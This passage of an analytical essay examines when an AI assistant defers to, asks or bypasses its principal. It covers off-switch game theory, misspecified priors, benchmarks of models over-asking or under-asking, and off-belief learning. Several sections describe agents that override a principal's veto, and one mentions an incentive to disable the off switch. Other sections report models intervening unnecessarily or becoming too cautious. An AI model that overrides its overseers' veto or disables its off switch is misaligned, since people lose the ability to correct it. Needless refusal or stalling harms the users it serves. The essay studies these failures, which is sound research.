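At β = 20 the agent does better to book the sea without waiting. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the value that would be lost if interruptions were random. The first is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when her decisions depend more closely on U. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch, because the car knows well enough what to do and the toddler's decisions have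 little to do with whether the car is driving safely.

### When the principal makes mistakes

The first premise critics deny is that she stops an action exactly when it would be bad for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows her any pattern of mistakes and the robot any beliefs about U. It shows that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average benefit if good, its average harm if bad, and the probability that she decides correctly in each case.

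The expression in their proof (the printed theorem has a misprint) implies that waiting beats acting at once if the expected harm she correctly prevents is larger than the expected benefit she mistakenly blocks. In the holiday case, this means

6(1 − p) × P(she refuses | she prefers C) > 4p × P(she refuses | she prefers B).

The two kinds of mistake have different effects on whether the agent should wait. Suppose a principal hates to disappoint people, so she accepts every good proposal and half of the bad ones. At p = 0.7, her veto prevents an expected loss of 0.9 and blocks no gain, so the agent should still wait. Another principal distrusts anything new, so she refuses every bad proposal but also 70% of the good ones. Her veto prevents an expected loss of 1.8 but blocks an expected gain of 1.96, so the agent should book the sea without waiting.

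An agent that bypasses the second principal does what is best for her on average, if it is right about her. Neth reports that Milli and colleagues (2017) also argue that AI agents should not always defer to people who behave irrationally. This is a reason to reject deference as a universal rule, but without that rule the principal's safety depends on the agent's estimate of her competence.

### When the agent starts with the wrong beliefs

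Theorem 1 does not require the agent's initial beliefs about her preferences to be accurate. If she never makes a mistake, an agent with a badly wrong p still loses nothing by waiting. Once she can err, p matters a great deal. If she gives the wrong response with probability ε whatever she prefers, waiting is better than booking the sea at once only when

ε/(1 − ε) < 1.5(1 − p)/p.

At p = 0.7 the agent should wait unless she errs more than about 39% of the time. At p = 0.95 the limit is about 7%, and at p = 0.99 it is 1.5%. So an agent that is mistakenly 99% sure she loves the sea will bypass her if it thinks she misspeaks 2% of the time. If it has ruled out that she prefers the mountains, it will treat every refusal as a mistake. Neth cites both Milli and colleagues and Carey (2018) on failures of deference caused by such misspecified models.

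Neth thinks this undermines the main attraction of the off-switch game. Nobody can write down exactly what people want, so its proponents suggested an agent that is uncertain about this and defers to people. But if people's responses can mislead the agent, whether it defers depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. Writing down the correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard as writing down the correct reward function.

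Designers could try to make the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this for a robot that gets a noisy signal of a customer's utility before it moves. More uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but it was most useful to the customer when its uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule would give. Excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, because a very uncertain robot cannot tell which one to propose.

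They also mention a problem that would remain even with a perfect prior and a rational human. In their game, the robot can learn what she wants only from her veto. If it had another source of information, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

### When deferring differs from learning

In Neth's second hotel example, a little noise in Alice's answers is enough to stop Rob deferring to her. Rob's range for Alice's utility is again −10 to 90, so he is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. With probability ε she gives the wrong response, perhaps because the line is bad, she deceives herself or she has some reason to mislead him. Proposing the hotel is then worth 40.5 − 41ε and booking it at once is worth 40, so Rob stops deferring when ε is above about 1.2%.

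This is consistent with Good's theorem, even though Rob meets all of its assumptions. The theorem gives him a reason to listen to Alice but not to obey her, and deferring means doing what she says, which removes his option of booking anyway after she refuses. At ε = 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing her response while keeping the choice is worth exactly 40, because he would book whatever she said.

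Neth worries most about irreversible choices, such as a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A confident agent might carry out such a plan without asking, but one that understands the stakes has more reason to wait. If a week in the wrong place were worth −20 to the principal instead of 0, the limit on ε at p = 0.99 would rise from 1.5% to about 6%. The greater danger is an agent that is also wrong about how bad a mistake would be.

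A defender of the off-switch game could accept all this and reply that such an agent would still defer nearly all the time. Neth answers that a single failure could be catastrophic, and misleading signals are too common to assume failures would be extremely rare.

### Agents that refuse free information

Some agents would not want the principal's answer even if getting it took no time or effort. In Neth's first example, an agent with one of Buchak's cautious risk functions may avoid evidence because it could be misleading.

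Suppose the agent squares its probabilities about what the principal prefers, and can consult her old friend, who is right 70% of the time. At p = 0.7, without consulting him, it would book the lake, worth 6. It knows that if it asked him, it would book the sea if he said "sea" and the lake otherwise, giving her 10 with probability 0.49, 6 with probability 0.42 and 0 with probability 0.09. The agent values this prospect at 0.91² × 6 + 0.49² × 4, or about 5.93. Because this is less than 6, it refuses the friend's free opinion, which an expected-utility maximiser would value at 0.42.

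So a designer who makes an agent cautious may also make it less willing to consult anyone. The effect in this example is small, and it disappears if the answer is reliable. A truthful answer from the principal herself is worth 10 for certain, and no risk function lowers the value of a certain outcome. Neth also notes that agents that use imprecise probabilities and are averse to ambiguity can refuse free information.

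Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that any real agent could be certain of this. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and even approximate updating can be. An advanced agent would also know that it is a physical system whose reasoning can go wrong. In earlier work, Neth showed that for any positive probability of updating incorrectly, there is some situation in which maximising expected utility requires the agent to refuse free information. The agent is therefore not guaranteed to accept free information, but the result doesn't show how often it would refuse.

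### Close calls and incomparable options

Wängberg and colleagues model an error-prone human as someone who, with some probability, tries to minimize her own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this counterintuitive. In their main model, the human sees each option's utility with random noise added, so she mostly confuses options that are close in value. The robot estimates her utilities from the choices she reports, then acts, defers or does nothing.

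| | The robot is certain of her utilities | The robot is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is best |
| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on how uncertain the robot is and how often she errs |

These results agree with the original game's, but Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for each message. Any penalty breaks the tie in the first cell, so a robot that is certain of the human's utilities never defers to her, even if she never errs. They conclude that a human who values the off switch should not penalise the robot for consulting her.

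Benavoli and colleagues then consider a human who cannot tell two options apart when their utilities differ by less than some limit. If that limit were 5, a sea-lover offered the sea or the lake would say that either would do, although the sea is worth 4 more to her. Her reply leaves both options open, so the value of deferring is no longer a single number, and they subtract a small penalty for the imprecision. When the two options are this close, a robot that knows her utilities always has something better to do than defer. A robot that is unsure of them may or may not defer, and it will defer less often if it judges her reply by the worse of the two options than if it judges by the better one.

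The table of results stays nearly the same for a human with several utility functions, if an option counts as "best" when no alternative is better on all of them. Often no option is better than the others on all of them, and the robot's choice is then undetermined. Benavoli and colleagues expect robots to defer more in such cases, because several utility functions are harder to estimate than one, but they do not prove it.

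In 1,000 simulations, Benavoli and colleagues gave a robot 30 noisy choices and compared four ways of estimating the human's utility from them. The robot never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate. It sometimes deferred under the three methods that tracked uncertainty, which differed little from one another. They conclude that developers should avoid models that do not represent uncertainty, because such models risk disabling their own off switch. This conclusion goes further than the result, because they count any decision not to defer as disabling the switch, but an assistant that books a hotel without asking has not stopped its principal from cancelling the booking.

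In all of these models, the human has the facts she needs to judge the proposal. Later work on a partially observable off-switch game drops this assumption. The models also take the robot's beliefs about her response as given, although a robot that never waits for her response will never test those beliefs.

### When one action suits every preference

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler rule for deciding whether to ask, one that doesn't use probabilities or costs. The agent lists the actions that are acceptable under each set of preferences its principal might have. If some action is on every list, the agent takes it. If every list has an action but no action is on all of them, the agent asks her about the preference that determines which action is acceptable. If nothing can satisfy her requirements, it proposes the smallest permitted change to them.

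In one example, four people are choosing one of four apartments, and the rule picks the apartment whose lowest ranking by any resident is highest. One resident hasn't said whether she prefers apartment 3 to apartment 1. Apartment 1 wins either way, so the agent should choose it without asking. In the companion task, the same resident hasn't said whether she prefers apartment 1 to apartment 2. The winner there depends on her answer, so the agent has to ask. If the group instead demands a rent of at most 7,000 and a commute of at most 18 minutes, no apartment qualifies. Learning more about anyone's tastes would not help, so the agent should suggest raising one of the limits.

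The test is closely related to Good's theorem. If "acceptable" means best, as it does in the apartment tasks, a full and truthful answer has no value to an expected-utility maximiser exactly when one action is best under every preference it considers possible. An agent that follows the test therefore asks in exactly those cases where an answer could improve its choice, however small the improvement. In the holiday case at p = 0.999, it still has to ask, although an answer is worth only 0.01.

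In the lakeside town example, whether the agent asks depends on what counts as "acceptable". If only the best holiday is acceptable, the agent must ask, because the lake is best for neither a sea-lover nor a mountain-lover, even if it is worth 9.9 to both. If any holiday worth at least 6 is acceptable, the lake is acceptable to both and the agent books it without asking. Li and colleagues distinguish their test from minimax regret, which can select a compromise like the lake.

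### How often language models ask without needing to

Li and colleagues used the test to write 4,320 prompts about apartments, meeting times, allocating objects and matching pairs. The model should act on half of them. On the rest, it should ask about a preference, ask which rule the group wants to use, or propose a change to the requirements. GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response for 92.57% of the prompts. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on prompts that already gave it enough information to act, so it was wrong on about 14% of those and less than 1% of the others.

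Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them in cases where action was justified. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were more balanced. It intervened unnecessarily in 11.3% of the cases where it should have acted, and failed to intervene in 5.5% of the cases where it should have intervened. The tasks came in pairs that differed in whether the model needed to intervene, and Astra handled both tasks correctly in 85.56% of pairs.

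A model that asks too often may understand when to ask but fail to work out that the same apartment is the best choice either way. Asking is then a sensible response to its doubt. The benchmark also doesn't penalize questions, so it doesn't measure how much harm unnecessary ones would do.

The required answer format affected both the models' decisions and their wording. Li and colleagues gave the models 2,160 of the tasks under three sets of instructions. The first was the original prompt. The second specified every field of the answer in JSON, a structured text format. The third also required evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

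| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 92.59% | 85.74% | 92.08% |
| Every field specified | 94.58% | 90.56% | 95.79% |
| Every field specified, plus evidence | 97.59% | 94.21% | 96.99% |

The percentages measure only whether the model chose the right kind of response. All of Astra's answers were readable under all three sets of instructions, so tidier formatting cannot explain its improvement. The result in the last row probably arises because a model that has to write down the best action under each preference carries out the test as it answers. The format had a larger effect on a separate set of task pairs, which Li and colleagues matched on superficial clues. Specifying the fields raised the share of pairs Astra got entirely right from 76.67% to 98.33%.

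The format mattered even more for whether an answer was usable. With the original prompts, only 50.79% of Astra's answers passed the full check on content. In all 720 tasks with impossible requirements, Astra correctly identified that it should propose a change, but none of those answers passed because they left out a field that the prompt had not clearly requested. When the prompt specified every field, 94.40% of its answers passed, so the lower figure is a poor measure of its judgement.

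Reminding the models that they could intervene made little difference once the instructions specified every field. When Li and colleagues gave the models four candidate answers to choose from, Astra and Gemini improved, but Claude's accuracy fell from 90.56% to 83.43% and its unnecessary interventions nearly doubled.

### When the model has to notice what is missing

Unlike the apartment prompts, a real request usually doesn't specify which comparison is unknown, and models may then ask too few questions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) created 285 incomplete tasks by taking long tasks from three existing tests of AI agents and deleting details such as a file's location or the threshold for a "top" customer. The agents could question a language model that played the user and knew the missing details.

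Researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks that involved using software tools. They had kept only tasks that it and two other models could do, and with no details missing, it had succeeded on every task at least once in three attempts. When details were missing, it succeeded on 47% of the tasks if it had nobody to ask and 78% if it could ask.

| Model, on the tool-use tasks | Attempts in which it asked | Success without asking | Success when it could ask |
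| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |

GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked far more questions and, by Pu and colleagues' measure, gained less than half as much per question. Frequent asking helped on programming tasks, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing, though it had started higher, at 79%.

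These models date from late 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. It makes sense that the two studies got different results, because in the apartment tasks a model sees the gap and has to judge whether it matters, whereas here it first has to notice that something is missing. Pu and colleagues found that vague wording, such as "the file", could do more harm than deleting the detail, because it often led agents to confidently assume the wrong thing.

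The agents also asked fewer questions when asking would burden the user more. In 300 attempts at the tool-use tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions said the user was waiting to help, and 124 when they said the user was very busy. Its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points when the user was waiting and 16.7 when the user was busy. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, about half as much per question as the first 124, which is consistent with the model dropping its less useful questions first.

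### Calculating whether to ask

A model can also estimate the value of a question explicitly. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model first assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers and their probabilities, then works out how each answer would change its beliefs about what the user wants and its best action. It asks the question with the largest expected gain if that gain exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts. After each answer, it repeats the calculation.

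The usual alternative is for the agent to ask whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold, but this rule ignores the stakes. An agent with a threshold of 0.8 would always ask at p = 0.7. If all the holiday payoffs were a tenth as large, the answer would raise the expected payoff by only 0.3, but the agent would still ask, even though asking lowers the payoff by 1.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, recommending a flight and shopping online. They compared it with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, used their own judgement or followed a confidence threshold. They tuned the number of questions and the threshold for each task and penalty for asking. Without any tuning, their method matched or beat the best of these agents in 18 of 20 conditions, with a lead of up to 1.36 points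 of utility.

It did worse when questions were expensive. In a game that combined animals, worth 1 point each, with diagnoses worth 10, Gemini scored as follows:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When questions carried the highest penalty, the best alternative was to ask none. An agent with accurate probabilities would have stopped asking too, since it asks only when it expects to gain. The negative score therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' stated probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals. The method also depends on the model's predictions of how the user would answer. If a wrong prediction leads the model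 not to ask, it gets no answer that could correct the mistake.

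## Beliefs about choices that are never reached

An agent that acts without asking relies on a belief about what its principal would have said. That belief can stay wrong indefinitely because nothing tests it. In game theory, the path is the series of moves that people actually make, and an off-path choice is what someone would do at a point the path doesn't reach. If the agent books the lakeside town (A) without asking, the principal's answer to a proposal to go to the sea (B) is an off-path choice, and the agent's decision may depend on what it believes that answer would be.

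### A veto that nobody uses

Suppose the agent has a stream of new customers and can't tell which half of them prefer the sea. For each customer, it can book the lake at once or propose the sea, as in the off-switch game. A customer who refuses gets the lake. Sea-lovers always accept. Mountain-lovers refuse with probability r, and the others let the booking go ahead because they are too polite to object or don't read the message. Proposing is then worth

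0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6r = 5 + 3r,

which is more than the lake's 6 when r is above 1/3.

| The agent believes r is | r is really | What it does | What it expects | What customers get on average | What the other choice would give |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | books the lake | 6 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | proposes the sea | 7.7 | 5.6 | 6 |

The agent that underestimates r gives up 1.7 on every booking. It expects its customers to be fairly happy by the lake, and they are, so it never sees evidence of its mistake.

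The agent that overestimates r loses only 0.4 per booking and does get evidence. If it is sure that half its customers prefer the sea, it expects 45% of them to refuse, and it will notice that only 10% do. But if it is also unsure of p, it can't infer r from the refusals alone. 10% would also refuse if r were 1 and 90% of customers preferred the sea, and proposing would then be worth 9.6. To tell the two cases apart, the agent has to find out which accepted holidays were unwanted, for example by asking customers when they get home.

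Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique*, describe the same asymmetry in economic policy. A government that adopts a bad policy because of a false belief gets evidence against that belief from the results, but people whose false belief keeps them from acting may never correct it unless they experiment enough.

### What an equilibrium requires off the path

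The usual definition of equilibrium, due to John Nash, allows some odd results in the veto game. Suppose every mountain-lover plans to accept the sea if the agent proposes it. The plan doesn't lower their payoff, because the agent knows about it and books the lake instead of proposing the sea. This is an equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing alone, even though customers get 6 when they could average 8 and the agent wants the same thing they do.

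The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson excluded such cases in 1982 with a stricter definition, sequential equilibrium. It requires each player's plan to be the best available at every point where that player might have to move, including points that the players never reach. A mountain-lover who hears the proposal gets 6 by refusing and 0 by accepting, so she must plan to refuse, and the agent then proposes the sea.

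The definition also restricts what players believe at unreached points, where Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. Kreps and Wilson imagine that everyone makes every possible move by mistake with some tiny probability, apply Bayes' rule to those mistakes, and then let the probabilities shrink towards zero. Suppose the agent expects no customer to write before it books, but one sends a blank message. If mountain-lovers were three times as likely as sea-lovers to do this by accident, p would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, however rare such accidents were. The definition allows any ratio, so it alone gives the agent very little guidance on how to interpret a surprise.

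*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) instead weakens the requirements of Nash equilibrium. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about the situations that play reaches but may be false about the rest. The agent that wrongly believes r is 0.2 is in such an equilibrium. It would also book the lake if that belief were true, so an observer who saw only the bookings could not tell whether the agent was mistaken.

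Levine and Fudenberg also gave conditions under which play in a self-confirming equilibrium must look like play in some Nash equilibrium. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to one of these results.

An agent can sometimes correct an off-path belief by reasoning alone. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine refine self-confirming equilibrium by having players use what they know about each other's payoffs to predict off-path behaviour. The holiday agent doesn't know which preferences a customer has, but it knows that anyone who prefers the mountains would also rather have the lake than the sea. A customer who prefers the mountains will therefore refuse if she acts on her preferences, so the agent needs some other reason to believe that r is 0.2, such as evidence that customers ignore their messages.

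### Why some false beliefs survive experiments

An agent can also test its belief by proposing the sea a few times. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that r is 0.9 and a 90% chance that it is 0.2. A proposal is then worth 5.81 on average, 0.19 less than the lake. If 20 proposals would settle the question, the trial loses an average of 3.8 in total and has a one in ten chance of gaining 1.7 on every later booking. The expected gain outweighs the loss if the agent expects to make at least 23 later bookings. An assistant with thousands of customers should therefore run the trial, but one that books a single holiday a year for one woman probably shouldn't.

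*Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) examines which false beliefs survive among people who learn rationally and care about the future. Its main example is a law of Hammurabi, under which a man accused of a crime had to jump into the river. If he drowned, the accuser got his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. The law discourages false accusations only if people believe that the guilty are more likely to drown.

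Teaching people that lightning strikes criminals would be much simpler, but the paper argues that this belief would not last. Patient young people would commit a few crimes, find that lightning struck them no more often than anyone else, and keep committing crimes. The belief about the river is more durable because accusers can test it only after a crime. Since the law deters crime, they rarely get the chance, and anyone who did try a false accusation would probably wait a long time for another chance to use what he learned. The paper describes the false belief about lightning as one step off the path and the one about the river as two.

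The holiday agent's belief about r is one step off the path, since a single proposal begins to test it. But customers can have false beliefs too. Suppose mountain-lovers accept every proposal because they think refusing would cancel the whole trip, which they would like even less than a week by the sea. An agent that experiments will correctly learn that they never refuse, and it will go back to booking the lake. Customers then get no more proposals, so nobody discovers that a refusal would have led to the lake. The paper's formal results cover only games in which players see all earlier moves. Here the preferences are hidden, but the reasoning is similar. The agent could easily solve the problem by stating in each proposal what happens if the customer says no.

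### Silence as evidence

An agent may also draw conclusions from what its principal hasn't said. Suppose she has seen the plans for her holiday and made no comment. If she preferred the sea (B) she would have said nothing, and if she preferred the mountains (C) she would have spoken up with probability s. By Bayes' rule, her silence raises p from 0.5 to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − s)) = 1/(2 − s).

| Chance that a mountain-lover would have spoken (s) | p after silence | The agent books |
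| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | B |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | B |

The agent gambles on the sea when p is above 0.6, which happens when s is above 1/3. The threshold is the same as for the veto because in both cases an objection keeps some mountain-lovers from ending up by the sea.

If a sea-lover would have spoken with probability t, the principal's silence multiplies the odds that she prefers the sea by (1 − t)/(1 − s). When s and t are equal, silence doesn't change the odds, however likely she is to speak. A small difference between s and t has more effect when both kinds of principal usually speak. If s is 0.9 and t is 0.8, silence raises p from 0.5 to 0.67, but if they are 0.2 and 0.1, it raises p only to 0.53.

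Here the choice that never happens is what this principal would have said if her preferences had been different. An agent with many customers can learn about this by counting how many speak up, because some mountain-lovers do. If half its customers prefer the mountains, 45% of customers will speak up when s is 0.9 and 10% when it is 0.2. So, unlike the agent that never proposes the sea, an agent that misjudges s gets evidence against its belief even while it books the lake for everyone who is silent. An agent that has seen only one principal stay silent once can't check its belief this way.

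### When she could not have chosen otherwise

The calculation assumes that she was able to object. If the message went to her spam folder, either kind of principal would have been silent. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a robot watches a woman buy an expensive packet of peanuts. The shop also has a cheaper, larger packet in dull wrapping, but she hasn't noticed it. The robot assumes that she compared the two and concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

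Freedman and colleagues use much the same model of human choice as inverse reward design. The probability that a person with preferences θ picks option c from a choice set C is

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β r_θ(c′)),

where r_θ(c) is how good c is by her standards, β is how reliably she picks good options, and the sum covers every option c′ in C. The robot sees c and works backwards to θ. Every option it thinks she passed over affects the result, so it can misinterpret a choice that it observed perfectly. If she picks something that the robot thought impossible, the mistake is obvious and the robot can fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues look at the cases where it gets no such warning.

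They tested these on simulated grids containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person showed the robot the best route in her choice set, and the robot inferred how she felt about lava and long routes, once using her real choice set and once using a wrong one. Regret is how much worse the robot did, by her true preferences, because of the wrong set. It can be negative, since the wrong set sometimes happens to lead to a more accurate inference.

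| Class | The robot's error about her options | Could she choose the best option? | Mean regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | leaves some out | yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | adds some | yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | leaves some out and adds others | yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | adds some | no | 0.228 |
| B3 | leaves some out and adds others | no | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did. The mean for B3 is high because of a few disastrous trials, and one of its 24 trials accounts for half of the total regret.

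In B3, the option she picks can be the worst one on the robot's list, and the robot then concludes that she wants the opposite of what she wants. In one example, the person had only two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The other routes on the robot's list were shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that she liked both lava and long routes. Similarly, if a travel site offered a mountain-lover only the sea or a week at home and she picked the sea, an agent that believed she had turned down the mountains would conclude that she preferred the sea.

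The errors in A1 and A2 cancel out exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove a general version. The expected regret is zero if she would make the same choice from either set and each set is equally likely to be hers or the robot's, because swapping the two sets turns every harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. But the proof depends on errors being equally likely in both directions. The researchers drew their choice sets at random, which they accept is unrealistic. In practice, an agent that knows all the options may be much more likely to overestimate what a person noticed than to underestimate it.

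They suggest that designers should lean towards giving the robot a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This is poor advice for interpreting silence. Suppose the principal could not object, but the agent includes objecting among her options and sets s at 0.9. It books the sea instead of the lake. If she loves the sea, the error is in A2 and she gains 4. If she loves the mountains, the error is in B2, because objecting would have been her best option and she didn't have it, and she loses 6. At p = 0.5, she loses 1 on average. The agent can't tell which class its error is in, because that depends on the preferences it is trying to discover.

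Freedman and colleagues' one realistic test also shows the danger of assuming that a person considered more options than she did. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end. The robot assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so it inferred that she had rejected it. The robot's regret was 0.666.

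### Reading nothing into past actions

An agent could avoid these errors by inferring from its principal's behaviour only what that behaviour strictly reveals. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to train such agents. The method was meant to solve a problem with AI systems that learn cooperative games by playing with copies of themselves. These systems invent private conventions and fail with partners who don't share them.

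In one of the researchers' games, Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10, a wrong one loses them 10, and declining to guess earns them 0.5. Alice can switch on a light for free, pay 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for a reward of 1. The light is useful only if they agree on what it means. If Bob always guesses, and q is the probability that he reads the light as Alice intends, using the light has an expected reward of 20q − 10, which is more than the net 5 from removing the barrier only when q is above 0.75.

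Agents that trained with copies of themselves always used the light. Hu and colleagues also paired agents from separate training runs. About half of these pairs scored 10, and the rest scored −10. Agents trained with off-belief learning removed the barrier and scored 5 with every partner.

The method makes different assumptions about the past and the future. The agent treats all moves so far as coming from a fixed policy π₀ and expects all later moves to come from π₁, the policy it is learning. Its estimate of its prospects, given what it has observed (τⁱ), is

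V(τⁱ) = E[V^π₁(τ)], with τ drawn from the histories that π₀ would make likely given τⁱ.

If π₀ picks moves at random, the agent can't infer anything from a past move about what its partner knew or wanted. It can use the move only for what the rules guarantee, such as that Bob can see the pet once the barrier is gone. Hu and colleagues call this grounded information. They prove that a given π₀ leads to only one π₁ if the agents take turns and choose with a little randomness, so developers who have never met could in principle train compatible agents.

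In the holiday case, this agent (level 1) infers nothing from the principal's past silence, so it keeps p at 0.5 and books the lake if it can't make a proposal. But it expects the principal to act sensibly in future, so it trusts a mountain-lover to veto the sea. If it can propose the sea, it does, because proposing is worth 8. An agent that also expects the principal's future moves to be random would value the proposal at 5.5 and book the lake. Hu and colleagues found the same difference in the pet game, where agents that assumed a random partner ended the game for 1.

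Repeating the method gives higher levels. A level 2 agent assumes that past moves came from level 1, so it can learn from what the principal didn't do. Suppose p is 0.7 and the principal can tick a box that bars beach hotels. A level 1 agent ignores an empty box and books the sea, since 7 is more than 6. If she ticks the box, it books the lake. Ticking the box therefore helps mountain-lovers and hurts sea-lovers. A level 2 agent expects mountain-lovers to tick it, so an empty box makes the agent nearly certain that the principal loves the sea.

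A drawback of off-belief learning is that words alone never acquire a meaning. A level 1 agent ignores the remark "I prefer the mountains", because a random speaker might have said it. A principal facing that agent has no reason to choose one remark over another, so in theory a level 2 agent learns nothing from the remark either, and the same holds at every higher level. Off-belief learning suits games whose rules force players to tell the truth, but an assistant trained strictly this way would be nearly useless at taking instructions.

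### How much interpretation people expect

Hu and colleagues' main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They use limited hints to tell a partner which of his cards have a certain colour or number, and the hints must be true. The maximum score is 25.

| Method | Average score with itself | With a separately trained version | With a model that imitates people |
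| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAD, an earlier self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play, which removes some arbitrary conventions | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents used a different network, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Most of the gain from interpreting a partner's moves came at level 2. An agent that doesn't interpret those moves is very reliable with unfamiliar partners, but it misses much of what a human-like partner is trying to convey.

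Later work has measured how far people depend on such meanings. *The Convention Gap* (2026) compares the level 1 agent's beliefs with an exact calculation from the literal content of the hints, and treats the beliefs as a trained version of that calculation. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, use the calculation to predict how often each play should fail. The convention gap, which is the amount by which the actual failure rate falls below the prediction, was 1.57 percentage points for level 1, 21.68 for level 5 and 26.16 for human players.

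On the conventions that people and agents shared, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. Much of the remaining difference came from hints that pointed to a card other than the one they described. None of the agents learned to use these hints as people do. The human players came from an online community that teaches its conventions, so ordinary people may rely on them less. A gap can also arise without any agreed code, because partners tend to hint at useful cards.

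Language models often make the opposite mistake to the level 1 agent and assume conventions that don't exist. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, described the pet game to them and told them to play well with unfamiliar partners. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that neither meaning of the light was more natural, but used it to mean a cat anyway. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated a dog as the natural meaning.

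| Model, playing Alice | Removes the barrier, low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

The models relied on the light in nearly all the other cases. More reasoning helped these three, but it made two smaller models worse because they became more likely to assume a shared convention that didn't exist. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy didn't help. When GPT-5.2 was told this, it removed the barrier about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise switched on the light whichever pet it saw.

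A short written principle worked much better. Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention, and every pairing of four models then scored exactly 5. But the principle made models too cautious. In a longer game, where partners had time to settle on a convention, GPT-5.2's average score with a copy of itself fell from 83 to 50 because it kept taking the safe option. Hayler and colleagues expect off-belief learning to have the same fault, but consider it better than the failures it replaces. The fault matters more for an assistant with a long-standing principal, because after a few years her silences may really mean something.

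### When ordinary probability is enough

A sceptic could say that none of this needs game theory. The number r is just the probability of a refusal, given that she prefers the mountains and hears the proposal, and s is a similar conditional probability. An agent with the right values for r and s needs only Bayes' rule and expected utility. Even a false belief that discourages people from testing it doesn't require another player. In the lightning example, people are mistaken about the weather, and a rational person could avoid a harmless restaurant for life after hearing a false rumour about it.

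The sceptic is right about the holiday examples so far, because r and s are fixed in them. Game theory is needed when the principal knows how the agent will respond and adjusts her behaviour to suit. Suppose that p is 0.5 and that the time and trouble of telling the agent her preference lowers a customer's payoff by between 0 and 20, with every amount equally likely. Customers know what the agent books for those who say nothing, and they speak only if it is worth the trouble.

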